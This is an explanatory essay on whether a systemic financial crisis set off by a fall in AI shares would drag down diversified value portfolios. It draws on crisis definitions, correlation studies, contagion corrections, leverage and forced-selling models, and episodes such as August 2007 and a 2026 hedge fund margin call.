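# Would a Systemic Financial Crisis During an AI Market Downturn Pull Down All Assets, Including Diversified Value Holdings?

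## The question, and what counts as a systemic crisis and a value holding

A share is part-ownership of a company, and its price depends on what investors expect the company to earn. By 2026 much of the American share market was priced on expectations about artificial intelligence. On 30 April 2026, seven technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla) were together worth $22.4 trillion, about 30 per cent of the whole market's $75.6 trillion (FTSE Russell, 2026). Such shares can fall quickly. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more than half its value in both 2018 and 2022, and AI shares sold off again in autumn 2026.

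Investors who fear a larger fall often spread their money across many cheap, slow-growing companies in other industries. This should help if the losses stay within AI. It may help much less if the fall sets off a systemic financial crisis, in which banks and markets stop working properly and companies with no connection to AI suffer too. The broadest fear is that all asset prices would fall together.

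### Two questions in one

That fear combines the claim that all assets fall once a systemic crisis is under way with the claim that a collapse in AI shares would probably cause one. Price records from earlier crises help test the first claim. The second depends on who has lent to AI companies, how much, and whether those lenders could absorb the losses. Someone can consistently believe that nearly every share falls in a systemic crisis and that an AI bust is unlikely to cause one.

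Some simple arithmetic keeps the two apart. Once AI shares have crashed, the chance that value shares fall steeply is

P(fall) = P(crisis) × P(fall, given a crisis) + P(no crisis) × P(fall, given no crisis).

Suppose, for illustration, that an investor sees a 15 per cent chance of a systemic crisis, a 90 per cent chance that value shares would fall steeply in one, and a 20 per cent chance that they would fall steeply without one. The overall chance of a steep fall is then 13.5 plus 17, or about 30 per cent, and more than half of that comes from the case without a systemic crisis. An ordinary recession can do a good deal of damage to a share portfolio, so avoiding a systemic crisis does not rule out losses.

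### What makes a crisis systemic

After the banking crisis of 2007–2009, three international financial bodies, the IMF, BIS and FSB, wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) for the G20 governments. It defines a systemic event as a disruption to financial services, such as lending, payment and trading, that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. A service counts as disrupted when people cannot get it or when its cost rises sharply.

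A share crash becomes systemic when it weakens the institutions that provide credit and they cut back their lending. A fall in prices alone does not meet this test. If it makes households poorer and they spend less, the economy may shrink badly, but the IMF, BIS and FSB treat that separately, as a wealth effect.

For banks there is a stricter test, with thresholds. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, require significant distress in the banking system (runs, losses or closures) together with significant government intervention. Intervention counts as significant if the authorities take at least three of six measures:

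- freezing deposits or closing the banks for a time
- nationalising important banks
- spending at least 3 per cent of a year's national output (GDP) on restructuring banks
- lending to banks on a scale of at least 5 per cent of their deposits and foreign liabilities
- guaranteeing bank debts widely
- buying assets from financial institutions worth at least 5 per cent of GDP

Severe enough losses count as a systemic crisis even without the second condition, for instance when more than a fifth of all loans have gone bad. The paper describes the thresholds as matters of judgment.

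Laeven and Valencia count 164 crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. Two were in the United States, a borderline case in 1988 and the crisis that began in 2007. The collapse of internet shares after March 2000 is not on the list, even though the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, lost nearly 80 per cent and a recession followed. The banking turmoil of March 2023 does not qualify either. Three American banks with combined deposits of $367 billion failed that spring, but emergency lending peaked at about 1 per cent of bank liabilities, and Laeven and Valencia credit early intervention with stopping the runs. Whether a shock becomes systemic therefore depends partly on what governments do in the first few days.

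The missing entry for 2000 is the best single reason to think a technology bust can stay contained, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the database covers only banks, and much of the risk in AI lending is held elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier slices of data-centre debt. Serious trouble among those lenders could disrupt credit and so meet the broader 2009 definition without causing a banking crisis.

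A sector bust is a narrower event, meaning a large, lasting price fall concentrated in one industry. In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) define a crash as a fall of half in an industry's price. They also run the test on returns relative to the market, which helps to separate an industry's own collapse from a market-wide slump. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) found that industries whose prices had shot up were substantially more likely to crash, but did not go on to earn unusually low returns on average. Goetzmann and colleagues found much the same in industry data from 1871 to 1938, a period that the earlier study had mostly left out. Industries that have boomed become more volatile, which makes both large gains and large losses more likely.

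### Value shares and diversification

A value share is cheap relative to the company's earnings, cash flow or book value (what the company owns minus what it owes, according to its accounts). A growth share is expensive on the same measures because investors expect the business to grow fast. If a company earns $5 a share and the share costs $50, a buyer pays ten times earnings. At $200, the multiple is forty.

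A value share can also be an AI share, because the label describes the share's price rather than the company's line of business. FTSE Russell divides large American companies between a growth index and a value index, and it can place part of one company in each. In FTSE Russell's (2026) preliminary figures for the June 2026 revision, Amazon went from 27 per cent value to 92 per cent. Apple and Microsoft, both wholly growth the year before, fell to 54 and 50 per cent growth, according to the investment consultant Callan. ClearBridge's *Big Shifts for Magnificent Seven in Russell Rebalancing* projected that Amazon would make up 6.7 per cent of the value index, Apple 5.7 per cent and Microsoft 4.6 per cent. Amazon and Microsoft are both hyperscalers, meaning companies that run very large cloud data centres, and at those weights they make up more than 11 per cent of the index together. Investors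 who buy a fund that tracks the index to avoid AI would therefore still have some exposure to it.

Diversification means spreading money over many holdings so that no single failure does much harm. With equal stakes in fifty companies, one bankruptcy costs 2 per cent of the portfolio. But if all fifty fall by 30 per cent, so does the portfolio, and owning five hundred companies that fell as far would not help. Spreading money across companies protects against losses that hit them separately. A portfolio of fifty value shares from ten industries is diversified as shares, but one that adds government bonds, gold and cash is also diversified across types of asset, and the two portfolios may perform very differently in a crisis.

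### Three readings of "all asset prices fall"

Taken literally, "all assets" includes cash, so the claim that a crisis would pull down all assets is false. A hundred dollars in cash is still a hundred dollars after a crash, although inflation can reduce what it buys, and a depositor can lose an uninsured balance if the bank fails. When the prices of other assets drop, the same cash buys more of them.

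A more serious reading limits the claim to risky assets: shares in every industry, the bonds of all but the strongest companies, property and commodities. If this version is right, a portfolio of only value shares gives little protection in a systemic crisis, however many companies it contains, while one with a large holding of cash or government bonds is better protected.

The phrase can also describe a few days or weeks in which people who need money sell whatever they can. Government bonds and gold may then fall along with shares before recovering. An investor saving for a pension thirty years away can mostly ignore such an episode, but someone who has borrowed against a portfolio can't, because the lender may demand repayment while prices are down.

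### How a crisis lowers the price of a sound company

To see why a healthy company with no AI business might lose value at all, it helps to write down what a share price consists of. In the standard account, a share is worth the cash that investors expect it to bring in, with later cash counting for less, minus something for the difficulty of selling it:

P = (1 − d) × [C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …]

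Here C₁, C₂ and so on are the expected cash flows per share in each future year. The required return, r, is the yearly return that investors demand for holding the share, and d is the discount that a seller must accept when buyers are scarce. If the cash flow is the same amount, C, every year and the share is easy to sell, the sum reduces to C/r. A share with a yearly cash flow of $5 and a required return of 8 per cent is then worth $62.50.

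A crisis can act on each of the three terms. Customers may buy less, which lowers the cash flows. Investors may become more fearful and demand a higher return. Some holders may have to sell at once to repay debts or meet withdrawals, and take whatever price they can get.

| What changes | Price | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $62.50 | – |
| No cash flow for two years, then $5 a year as before | $53.58 | 14% |
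| Required return rises from 8% to 10% | $50.00 | 20% |
| Sellers who cannot wait accept 15% less | $53.13 | 15% |
| All three together | $35.12 | 44% |

With these invented inputs, two years without any cash reduce the share's value less than a rise of two percentage points in the required return. A share can therefore fall a long way while the business behind it does fairly well.

These losses also differ in how they recover. The cash lost in the bad years never comes back, but a forced seller's discount disappears once the selling stops. A higher required return means a better deal for the next buyer, who pays $50 for $5 a year. The same fall is therefore a permanent loss for an investor who has to sell at the bottom and largely a temporary one for an investor who can wait.

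The required return also explains part of the appeal of value shares. When cash flows grow at a steady rate g, the price is C₁/(r − g). For a company growing at 5 per cent a year, a rise in r from 8 to 10 per cent cuts the price by 40 per cent, twice the fall for the company that does not grow. Growth shares promise most of their cash far in the future, and a higher r reduces the present value of distant cash the most. Value shares have this advantage only with respect to changes in the required return, and a cheap carmaker may well lose more of its cash flow in a recession than an expensive software company does.

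The required return on shares had room to rise in 2026. It consists of the yield on safe government bonds plus an equity premium, the extra return investors want for the risk of holding shares. In May the US Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that this premium was well below its historical average. A return to the average would by itself lower share prices, unless bond yields fell enough to offset it. The estimate covers the whole market, in which expensive technology companies have a large weight, so the premium on value shares may be higher.

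### The main positions

The pessimistic view dates from at least 2024, when people who fund AI safety research were warned that AI shares could crash even while the technology kept improving, for instance if AI revenues failed to double in a year. Such a crash would most likely come when other shares were also falling, and donors might lose half their capital. This could happen without a systemic crisis, since a recession or a rise in interest rates could bring down AI shares and everything else at once.

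Advocates of value shares expect the damage to be more selective. MoneyWeek's *How to prepare your portfolio for an AI crash* presents value shares as a hedge for people who want to stay entirely in the share market. A hedge, strictly defined, gains when another holding loses, but the article claims only that shares outside the AI boom may fall less or recover sooner. It also warns that a European power-equipment maker held in a value fund may still be a bet on data-centre construction.

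*What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, published by the consultancy Oliver Wyman in January 2026, distinguishes a stock market bust like the one after 2000 from a bust made worse by debt, as in 2008. The consultancy expects either to cause a serious recession, but it expects a wave of defaults to spread through lenders only in the second. It also allows for a milder outcome in which AI asset prices deflate without a wider sell-off.

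The Federal Reserve's position in November 2026 shows how the two questions can have different answers. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the central bank called the banking system sound and resilient, but warned in the same report that fast-growing debt and complicated financing in the AI build-out could create vulnerabilities. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a Fed governor, as saying that opaque financing can make sell-offs worse because it is "hard to know where risk resides". In a survey for the Fed's report, 87 per cent of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in the spring. The survey asked which shocks people had in mind, so it shows how widespread the worry is but does not estimate how likely a crisis is.

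## How the correlation between assets changes in a crash

Analysts usually judge how much protection diversification gives by looking at correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two assets' returns move together. At 1, whenever one asset's return is above its average, the other's is too, in fixed proportion. At -1, the other's is below its average, also in fixed proportion. At 0, the two returns have no linear relationship.

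According to a common saying, all correlations go to 1 in a crisis. In *When Diversification Fails*, Page and Panariello (2018) call this an oversimplification and an exaggeration, but they agree that risky assets move together more closely in falling markets than in rising ones. Several other studies have found the same.

### Measurements from past falls

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, compared monthly share returns in the United States with those in Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 1959 to 1996. The correlation between the American and British markets was 0.52 over the whole period. Using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare events, they estimated that it was 0.68 when returns were more than 10 percentage points below the monthly average, and 0.19 when they were more than 10 points above it. If returns had followed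 a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a constant correlation, both figures would have been about 0.21.

Across the four pairs of countries, the correlation averaged 0.51 for large falls and 0.12 for large rises. These estimates come from few observations, between 16 and 25 bad months for each market. The difference between falls and rises was statistically significant for Britain, France and Germany, but not for Japan.

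For investors choosing among American shares, the relevant correlations are those within the American market. Ang and Chen (2002), in *Asymmetric correlations of equity portfolios*, sorted American shares into portfolios by traits such as industry, company size and valuation, and compared each portfolio's weekly returns with the whole market's from July 1963 to December 1998. When a portfolio and the market both did badly, their correlation averaged about 0.88, compared with about 0.76 under a normal distribution. In good weeks, the normal distribution fitted most of the portfolios.

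In falling markets, the correlation between value shares and the market differed more from what a normal distribution implies than the correlation for growth shares did. Ang and Chen divided companies into fifths by the ratio of book value to market price. The gap was about 14 percentage points for the cheapest fifth and 4.5 points for the most expensive. It was even larger for utilities and oil companies, which many investors buy for safety.

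It would be easy to conclude that value shares followed the market down more closely than growth shares did, but that isn't so. The betas and volatilities in the same paper imply the correlations in this table. (Beta is the percentage by which an asset tends to move when the market moves 1 per cent.)

| | Value shares | Growth shares |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the market, both below average | 0.83 | 0.93 |
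| Correlation with the market, both above average | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Beta, both below average | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| Beta, both above average | 0.64 | 1.01 |

Value shares were usually less correlated with the market, but their correlation with it rose when it fell. They still tended to fall less than growth shares, though they gave less protection than their behaviour in good weeks suggested. The sample ends before the internet crash of 2000, so it contains no large technology bust.

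Page and Panariello measured the correlation between American and foreign shares from January 1970 to June 2017. It was 0.87 in the worst 1 per cent of months for American shares and -0.17 in the best 1 per cent. Because 1 per cent of the sample is only about six months, they also gave some weight to less extreme months to make the estimates steadier. Correlations were also higher in falling markets than in rising ones between value and growth shares, and between shares and corporate bonds, property and hedge funds. American government bonds were the main exception.

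Selecting months by one asset's return, as they did, avoids a problem in the two earlier studies. Alpha Architect's *The Myth of Diversification Reconsidered* summarises a 2021 paper in which Page and three co-authors criticise research that counts only the months when both assets fell. Such research leaves out a month when AI shares drop by 20 per cent and value shares rise, even though diversification has worked. After correcting the method, Page and his co-authors still found an unwelcome pattern in most pairs of six asset classes, using data up to December 2019, according to *Is Diversification a Myth?*, a note from State Street, where two of them work.

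All these samples end before the pandemic crash of 2020 and the AI boom. They show how risky assets have tended to behave in bad markets, but most of those markets fell for reasons that had little to do with technology.

### How volatility alone can raise correlation

Forbes and Rigobon showed in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (1999, final version 2002) that larger price swings in a crash can raise the measured correlation between two assets even if the link between them has not grown stronger.

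Let x be the return on the asset where the trouble starts and y the return on another asset, with

y = bx + e.

The number b is the strength of the link, and e is everything else that moves y. Suppose that e is unrelated to x. Write V(x) and V(e) for their variances, where variance is the average squared distance of returns from their mean. The variance of y is then b²V(x) + V(e), and the covariance of x and y, which measures how far they vary together, is bV(x). Correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Squaring it gives

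r² = b²V(x) / [b²V(x) + V(e)].

The squared correlation is therefore the share of y's variance that comes from x. If the correlation is 0.5 in calm times, its square is 0.25, so x contributes one part of y's variance for every three parts from e. If the variance of x then becomes five times as large while b and the variance of e stay the same, x contributes five parts for every three from e. The squared correlation rises to 5/8, and the correlation rises to 0.79.

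An observer would see a jump from 0.5 to 0.79 although a 1 per cent fall in x still lowers y by the same amount as before. The calculation can also run backwards. If r* is the correlation in the crash and d is the proportional increase in the variance of x (here 4, because the variance went from 1 to 5), the corrected figure is

r = r* / √[1 + d(1 − r*²)].

With r* = 0.79 this returns 0.5.

Forbes and Rigobon applied the correction to the Hong Kong crash of October 1997. They compared Hong Kong's returns with those of 27 other markets during the month after the crash and during the calmer period from January 1996 until the crash. The average uncorrected correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.53, but the corrected one rose only from 0.22 to 0.32. They defined contagion as a statistically significant increase in correlation after a shock. Fifteen countries met this definition before the correction,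 but only Italy did after it. The correction also removed nearly all the cases of contagion in the Mexican currency crisis of 1994 and the US stock market crash of 1987.

This is strong evidence that raw correlations exaggerate how much markets change in a crisis, but weaker evidence that nothing changed. A single month of returns leaves so much statistical uncertainty that the test can miss large shifts. For example, France's corrected correlation with Hong Kong rose from 0.25 in the calm period to 0.60 in the crash, but the test did not classify this as contagion.

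The correction also explains little of the difference in correlation between falls and rises. Volatile periods contain large gains as well as large losses, so if volatility alone raised correlations, they should be high during large gains too. Longin and Solnik found that they were not. They also simulated returns with changing volatility and constant correlation, and these failed to reproduce the high correlations they measured in large falls. Ang and Chen likewise allowed for the effect of selecting extreme weeks before comparing their results with the normal distribution.

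The correction also works only if x affects y without y affecting x, and if no hidden cause moves both. A crash in AI shares could easily break these conditions. A rise in interest rates would hit AI shares and value shares at once, and funds that have to repay loans may sell both.

Rigobon later became more sceptical of what such methods can establish. In a review of the field, *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (2016), he argued that two-way effects and missing common causes distort all the usual measures, and that the distortion changes with volatility. He concluded that no single technique solves the whole problem, and he called the distinction between contagion and ordinary links "tenuous".

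The correction can also err because it assumes that the variance of e stays the same. In a recession, companies face more problems of their own, so V(e) may rise too. Suppose V(e) and V(x) both become five times as large. If b did not change, the correlation would stay at 0.5. If analysts measured 0.79 instead, b must have more than doubled, but the formula would still return 0.5 and the change would be missed.

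### Why an investor should care less than a theorist

Economists want to know whether b changes because the answer affects policy. If crises create new links between otherwise sound markets, the case for emergency lending by governments and international bodies is stronger. An investor loses the same amount of money whether the link has strengthened or the original shock was larger.

Diversification also becomes less effective even when b stays constant. If fifty shares all follow the equation above, with equal links to x and independent movements of their own, each share's variance in the calm period has one part from x and three parts of its own. Holding all fifty in equal amounts almost eliminates their separate movements, so the portfolio's volatility (the square root of its variance) is about half that of a single share. In the crash, x contributes five parts, and the same portfolio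 is only about 20 per cent less volatile than a single share. Diversification still removes the same company-specific risk, but that risk is now a much smaller part of the total.

The dispute matters for predicting losses. If b is stable, an investor can estimate it in ordinary years and multiply it by the size of the feared crash to predict the loss. If b rises in a crash, that prediction will be too low. Page and Panariello cite a 2009 study by Leibowitz and Bova of a portfolio divided among American shares, foreign shares, emerging-market shares, property and bonds. During the 2008 crisis, the portfolio's beta rose from 0.65 to 0.95, and it did 9 percentage points worse than a simple mix of 60 per cent American shares and 40 per cent American bonds. An investor relying on the earlier beta would have expected the portfolio to lose about two-thirds as much as the share market, but it moved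 almost one for one with the market.

### Correlation and the size of a loss

Correlation does not measure how far prices move. Even if all assets fell together in a crash, one could lose ten times as much as another. The table shows invented monthly returns for a fund of AI shares and two other assets.

| Month | AI fund | Asset A | Asset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -20% | -1.7% | -10% |
| 2 | -10% | -0.7% | -14% |
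| 3 | +5% | +0.3% | -18% |
| 4 | -25% | -2.1% | -8% |
| 5 | -12% | -0.9% | -14% |
| **Total return** | **-50%** | **-5%** | **-50%** |
| **Correlation with AI fund** | | **0.99** | **-0.98** |

Asset A loses only 5 per cent, although its correlation of 0.99 with the AI fund, taken alone, would suggest that it offers no protection. Its beta, measured here against the AI fund rather than the whole market, is about 0.08, so when the fund falls 10 per cent, asset A's return tends to be 0.8 percentage points lower than when the fund is flat.

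Asset B loses half its value even though its correlation with the AI fund, close to -1, makes it look like an excellent hedge. Correlation compares each month's return with the asset's own average, so it ignores how large the average loss is. Average monthly losses of more than 12 per cent ruin investors in both the AI fund and asset B, but the correlation is negative because the two assets have their worst months at different times.

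Correlation should therefore be read alongside at least two other measures, beta and drawdown. Beta adds the relative size of the moves, though it too can miss a steady decline like that of asset B. Drawdown, the loss from an asset's last peak to its following low, measures that decline directly. Kinlaw, Kritzman and Turkington (2023) similarly regard correlation as a useful measure of diversification only under certain conditions in *Co-Occurrence*. For someone deciding whether to hold value shares, the likely drawdown is usually the most important of the three, because it determines how much money is left if they have to sell.

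### AI shares and the rest of the market before October 2026

American AI shares became less correlated with other American shares in the spring of 2026. Moneywise's *'Most companies are essentially failing'* (May 2026) cites Jim Paulsen, a former chief investment strategist at the Leuthold Group. He tracks the correlation over the previous twelve months between the daily price moves of "new era" technology shares and those of "old era" shares, such as banks and manufacturers. Paulsen described an "alarming drop" in this correlation during the rally that began after 30 March, but the article doesn't give its value.

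Over about two months, AI shares gained 36.2 per cent on average, while the rest of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 5.3 per cent. In mid-May, one in twenty companies in the index hit a one-year low while the index stood at a record high.

Paulsen took the drop in correlation as a sign that the rally in new era shares might not last, because after earlier drops those shares had paused or done worse than the market. There were only a few such episodes, so they are weak support for a forecast. A buyer of value shares might find the drop reassuring, since banks and manufacturers that did not follow AI shares up might not follow them down. Paulsen's warning concerns AI shares and does not address whether other assets are safe.

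The low reading is weak evidence about a crash, partly because it was measured during a boom. The studies above found the lowest correlations during strong rallies and much higher ones when the same markets fell. In data from before the 2008 crisis, mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out of pools of home loans, were among the few assets that seemed to move independently of falling shares. Page and Panariello found that they no longer did once the sample included the last quarter of 2008.

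A correlation measured in a boom also depends on which kind of news is moving prices. Suppose news about the whole economy moves AI shares and value shares equally, adding one unit of variance to each. News specific to value shares adds one more unit to their variance, while news specific to AI shares adds eight to theirs, because investors keep changing their minds about AI. The correlation between the two groups is then 1/√(2 × 9), or about 0.24.

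In a systemic crisis, the economy-wide variance might grow tenfold, an increase that Rigobon describes as common in such episodes. The correlation would then rise from 0.24 to 10/√(11 × 18), or 0.71, even if neither group's response to the economy changed. In a downturn confined to AI, only the variance of AI news would grow. If it grew from eight units to forty, for example, the correlation would fall from the same 0.24 to 0.11.

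## How leverage and forced selling carry losses from one asset to another

Correlations can rise in a crisis even if each asset responds to the economy as it did before. Forced selling changes that response. Debts, rules or withdrawals drive these sales, not the seller's view of what the asset is worth. If AI shares fall and an investor who also owns value shares has to raise cash, selling the value shares can push their price down even without news about those companies.

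### The loop in one fund

Suppose a fund owns $50 million of AI shares and $50 million of value shares. It has $25 million of its own capital and has borrowed the other $75 million, so its leverage (assets divided by capital) is 4. AI shares then fall by 20 per cent, which reduces the fund's assets to $90 million. Its debt is still $75 million, so its capital shrinks to $15 million and its leverage rises to 6, although it has borrowed nothing new.

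If the fund or its lender wants leverage back at 4, capital of 15 supports assets of only 60. The fund must sell 30 of assets to repay debt. If it sells in proportion to what it holds, 13.3 comes from AI shares and 16.7 from value shares, so more than half of what it sells is shares that had not lost anything.

For any fund that returns to its old leverage L, the rule is

forced sales = (L − 1) × loss.

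In response to a loss of 10, an owner with leverage of 4 sells assets worth 30, one with leverage of 2 sells 10, and one without debt sells nothing.

The sales also lower prices, by an assumed 1 per cent for every 2 of an asset sold. One small fund would barely move the market, so the fund in this example is best read as all the funds with similar holdings combined. For simplicity, the sales go through at the old price, and the drop then applies to whatever the fund still owns.

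| Stage | Assets | Capital | Leverage | Fund then sells | Of which value shares | Total fall in value shares after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 100 | 25 | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| AI shares fall 20% | 90 | 15 | 6.0 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 8.3% |
| After the first sale | 55.4 | 10.4 | 5.3 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 11.8% |
| After the second sale | 40.3 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 12.8% |
| When the selling ends | 33.9 | 8.5 | 4.0 | – | – | 13.2% |

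Value shares end 13 per cent lower although nothing has happened to the companies. AI shares end about 29 per cent down instead of 20, and the fund has lost two-thirds of its capital. The strength of the link between the two assets, b in the previous section, has gone from zero to a little under a half.

The rounds die out here because each dollar of the original loss causes only about 46 cents of further loss in the first round. If the price impact were a little more than twice as large, the second loss would exceed the first.

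In *Liquidity and Leverage* (2010), Adrian and Shin compared how leverage changed with balance sheet size in different parts of the American financial system. Households were mostly passive, so their leverage rose when their assets lost value. Commercial banks kept leverage roughly constant, as the fund in the example does. Large investment banks' leverage rose as their assets grew and fell as their assets shrank, so in a decline they sold more than they would have needed to keep leverage constant.

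Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009) distinguish two loops in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. In the loss spiral, falling prices reduce capital and force sales, as in the table. In the margin spiral, lenders can make this worse by raising margins when prices swing more widely. The margin is the share of a position that the borrower must fund with its own capital, so a leverage of 4 corresponds to a margin of 25 per cent. If lenders raise the margin to a third after the first fall in AI shares, leverage is capped at 3. The fund's capital of 15 then supports only 45 of assets, so it must sell 45 instead of 30. Value shares account for 25 of that, and they fall by 12.5 per cent in the first round instead of 8.3.

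In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the margin spiral arises because lenders often cannot tell forced selling from bad news about the asset. A lender who knew that forced selling had caused a price fall would have a reason to lend more, because the price would probably recover. Telling the two apart would be especially hard in an AI bust, when nobody would know how much of the fall reflected a lasting cut in expected AI profits.

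The model also has a threshold for forced selling. A fund that has borrowed well below its limit can take a loss without selling, so two funds with the same holdings but different levels of debt may behave quite differently after the same fall in prices.

### What the fund sells first

The example assumed sales in proportion to holdings. Other choices move the damage around a good deal.

| The fund sells | AI shares sold | Value shares sold | First-round fall in value shares | Further first-round fall in AI shares |
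|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 13.3 | 16.7 | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Value shares first | 0 | 30 | 15% | none |
| AI shares first | 30 | 0 | none | 15% |

Managers who want to minimise the loss on a sale start with whatever is easiest to sell. If the market for value shares is twice as deep as assumed above, so that sales of 4 lower the price by 1 per cent, selling all 30 there lowers it by 7.5 per cent. However, the shares of the largest AI companies are among the most heavily traded in the world, so a fund that owns them may well sell them first. A fund that owns small AI suppliers is more likely to sell its other holdings first.

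Some managers also dislike booking a loss and prefer to sell holdings that are still worth more than they paid. Those who bought AI shares early in a long boom may still have a profit on them after a 20 per cent fall, while those who bought late may have profits only on value shares.

Hedge funds are private investment funds that may borrow freely and bet on falling prices. *Hedge Fund Stock Trading in the Financial Crisis of 2007–2009* (Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi, 2012) found that they sold about 29 per cent of their shareholdings in the second half of 2008, mainly because of investor withdrawals and pressure from lenders. The funds concentrated their sales in volatile shares that were easy to sell. Shares in large AI companies fit that description better than most value shares do, which suggests that value shares would account for a disproportionately small part of the selling.

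Forced trading can also raise the prices of some assets. A fund that expects a share to fall can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and buying it back later. If losses force a fund that has bought AI shares and shorted value shares to close its positions, it must buy back the value shares, which pushes their price up.

### Shared owners

With many funds, the first-round effect on value shares is

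fall in value shares = price impact × sum over all funds of [(L − 1) × loss on AI shares × portfolio share in value shares].

For the single fund above, this is 0.5 per cent × 3 × 10 × 0.556, or 8.3 per cent. The spillover disappears if no leveraged fund holds both kinds of share, or if the market for value shares is so deep that selling them does not move their price. A short position counts as a negative portfolio share.

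This is a simple case of the model in Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar's *Vulnerable Banks* (2015). The full model handles any number of assets and institutions, and they applied it to European banks during the euro area's government debt crisis. In the model, a bank that owns none of a troubled government's bonds can still lose money, because banks that do own them sell other assets it holds. The model's main weakness is that it assumes proportional sales and a fixed price impact for each asset. The previous tables show how much the answer depends on both assumptions.

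Losses can spread from one asset to another even without borrowing. In *Running for the Exit* (2013), Cont and Wagalath model a fund that sells its holdings as its losses mount, for instance because its investors leave. The selling makes two assets correlated even if their prices would otherwise move independently, and the correlation is stronger when the fund's positions are large relative to the depth of the market. This correlation does not appear in calm years, so it is hard to predict from past data.

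*Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports International Monetary Fund (IMF) research on the effects of shared ownership. In periods of stress, shares most exposed to crowded hedge-fund positions fell about 4 percentage points further from peak to trough than the least exposed shares, and their volatility was about 10 points higher. These effects were stronger where the funds had borrowed more.

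A difference of four percentage points is modest next to the 30 or 40 per cent that shares can lose in a bad market. It may overstate the effect of crowding, since funds may gather in shares that would have fallen further anyway, but it also leaves out any selling that lowered both groups of shares together. The difference still gives investors a reason to check who else owns a value share, because a cheap company that is popular with hedge funds is more exposed to their AI losses than an equally cheap one that few of them own.

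### August 2007

The clearest case of forced selling in value shares came a year before the worst of the 2008 crisis. Many hedge funds were using computer-driven strategies to buy shares that looked cheap on measures such as book value and short those that looked expensive. Gains on one side were expected to offset losses on the other, so the risk seemed small and the funds borrowed heavily. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of them suffered record losses, although there was little news about the companies they held.

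Khandani and Lo reconstructed the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's losing shares and shorted the winners. Without leverage, it lost nearly 7 per cent from Tuesday to Thursday, a very large loss for such a strategy. On Friday it gained almost 6 per cent.

A follow-up study used records of individual trades to simulate portfolios built directly on valuation measures. The heaviest unwinding began when the market opened on Monday 6 August. It started with shares of financial companies, in trades that had bought shares with a high ratio of book value to price, so value shares were among the first to be sold.

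Khandani and Lo suspected that one or more funds with losses on mortgage investments had sold shares because shares were easier to turn into cash. Those first sales lowered the prices of shares that other funds also held, and those funds then had to cut their own positions. No one has identified the first seller with certainty, but the pattern of losses followed by a sharp rebound without company news fits forced selling much better than a reassessment of the businesses.

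The funds' losses are a poor guide to what an ordinary owner of value shares lost. The funds had borrowed heavily to bet on cheap shares and against expensive ones, so they lost on both bets as cheap shares fell and expensive ones rose. The S&P 500 ended that week slightly higher. Someone who owned a broad set of value shares without debt would have noticed little, while a highly leveraged fund could lose a third of its capital and miss the rebound.

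### How long the discount lasts

How quickly prices recover depends largely on whether anyone with cash is ready to buy. In August 2007, much of the fall reversed in a day. Coval and Stafford (2007) studied American mutual funds between 1980 and 2004 in *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets* and found slower recoveries. Most mutual funds borrow little, but their investors can withdraw money at short notice. When several funds with heavy withdrawals held the same share, their selling pushed down its price, which took more than a year to recover.

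Later work has made the size of such effects less certain. Wardlaw showed in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns* (2020) that a measure of selling pressure used in many studies after Coval and Stafford included the share's own return, so the measure itself produced part of the apparent price fall. Coval and Stafford avoided this error by using reported changes in funds' holdings. But funds choose which shares to sell and may start with those whose prospects have worsened, so some of the price fall may reflect those prospects rather than forced selling.

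An AI example came in July 2026 from a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. Its founder, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, had built it up to well over $20 billion in two years and had borrowed from banks to enlarge its bets. When AI shares fell, its lenders made margin calls, and it sold the debt-financed part of its share portfolio to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, according to Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*. Shares in the portfolio rose when the news came out. Citadel paid less than the market price, and no wider crisis followed, according to Peck (2026) in *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*.

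A single buyer with enough capital stopped the loop before the fund had to sell its holdings piece by piece. The fund's known positions were mostly in AI suppliers, such as memory-chip makers and a cloud-computing company, so it did not have many value shares to sell. A similar call on a fund with mixed holdings, or on ten funds in the same week, would be harder to absorb.

### Selling without debt

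Most index fund investors have not borrowed to invest, but their withdrawals can still spread losses. An index fund holds every share in an index, usually in proportion to the companies' market values, and sells a little of each to meet a withdrawal. In April 2026, seven technology companies made up about 30 per cent of the American market, so a $100 withdrawal from a fund tracking the whole market led it to sell about $30 of their shares and $70 of everything else. An investor who withdraws only because of worries about AI can therefore put most of the selling pressure on other companies.

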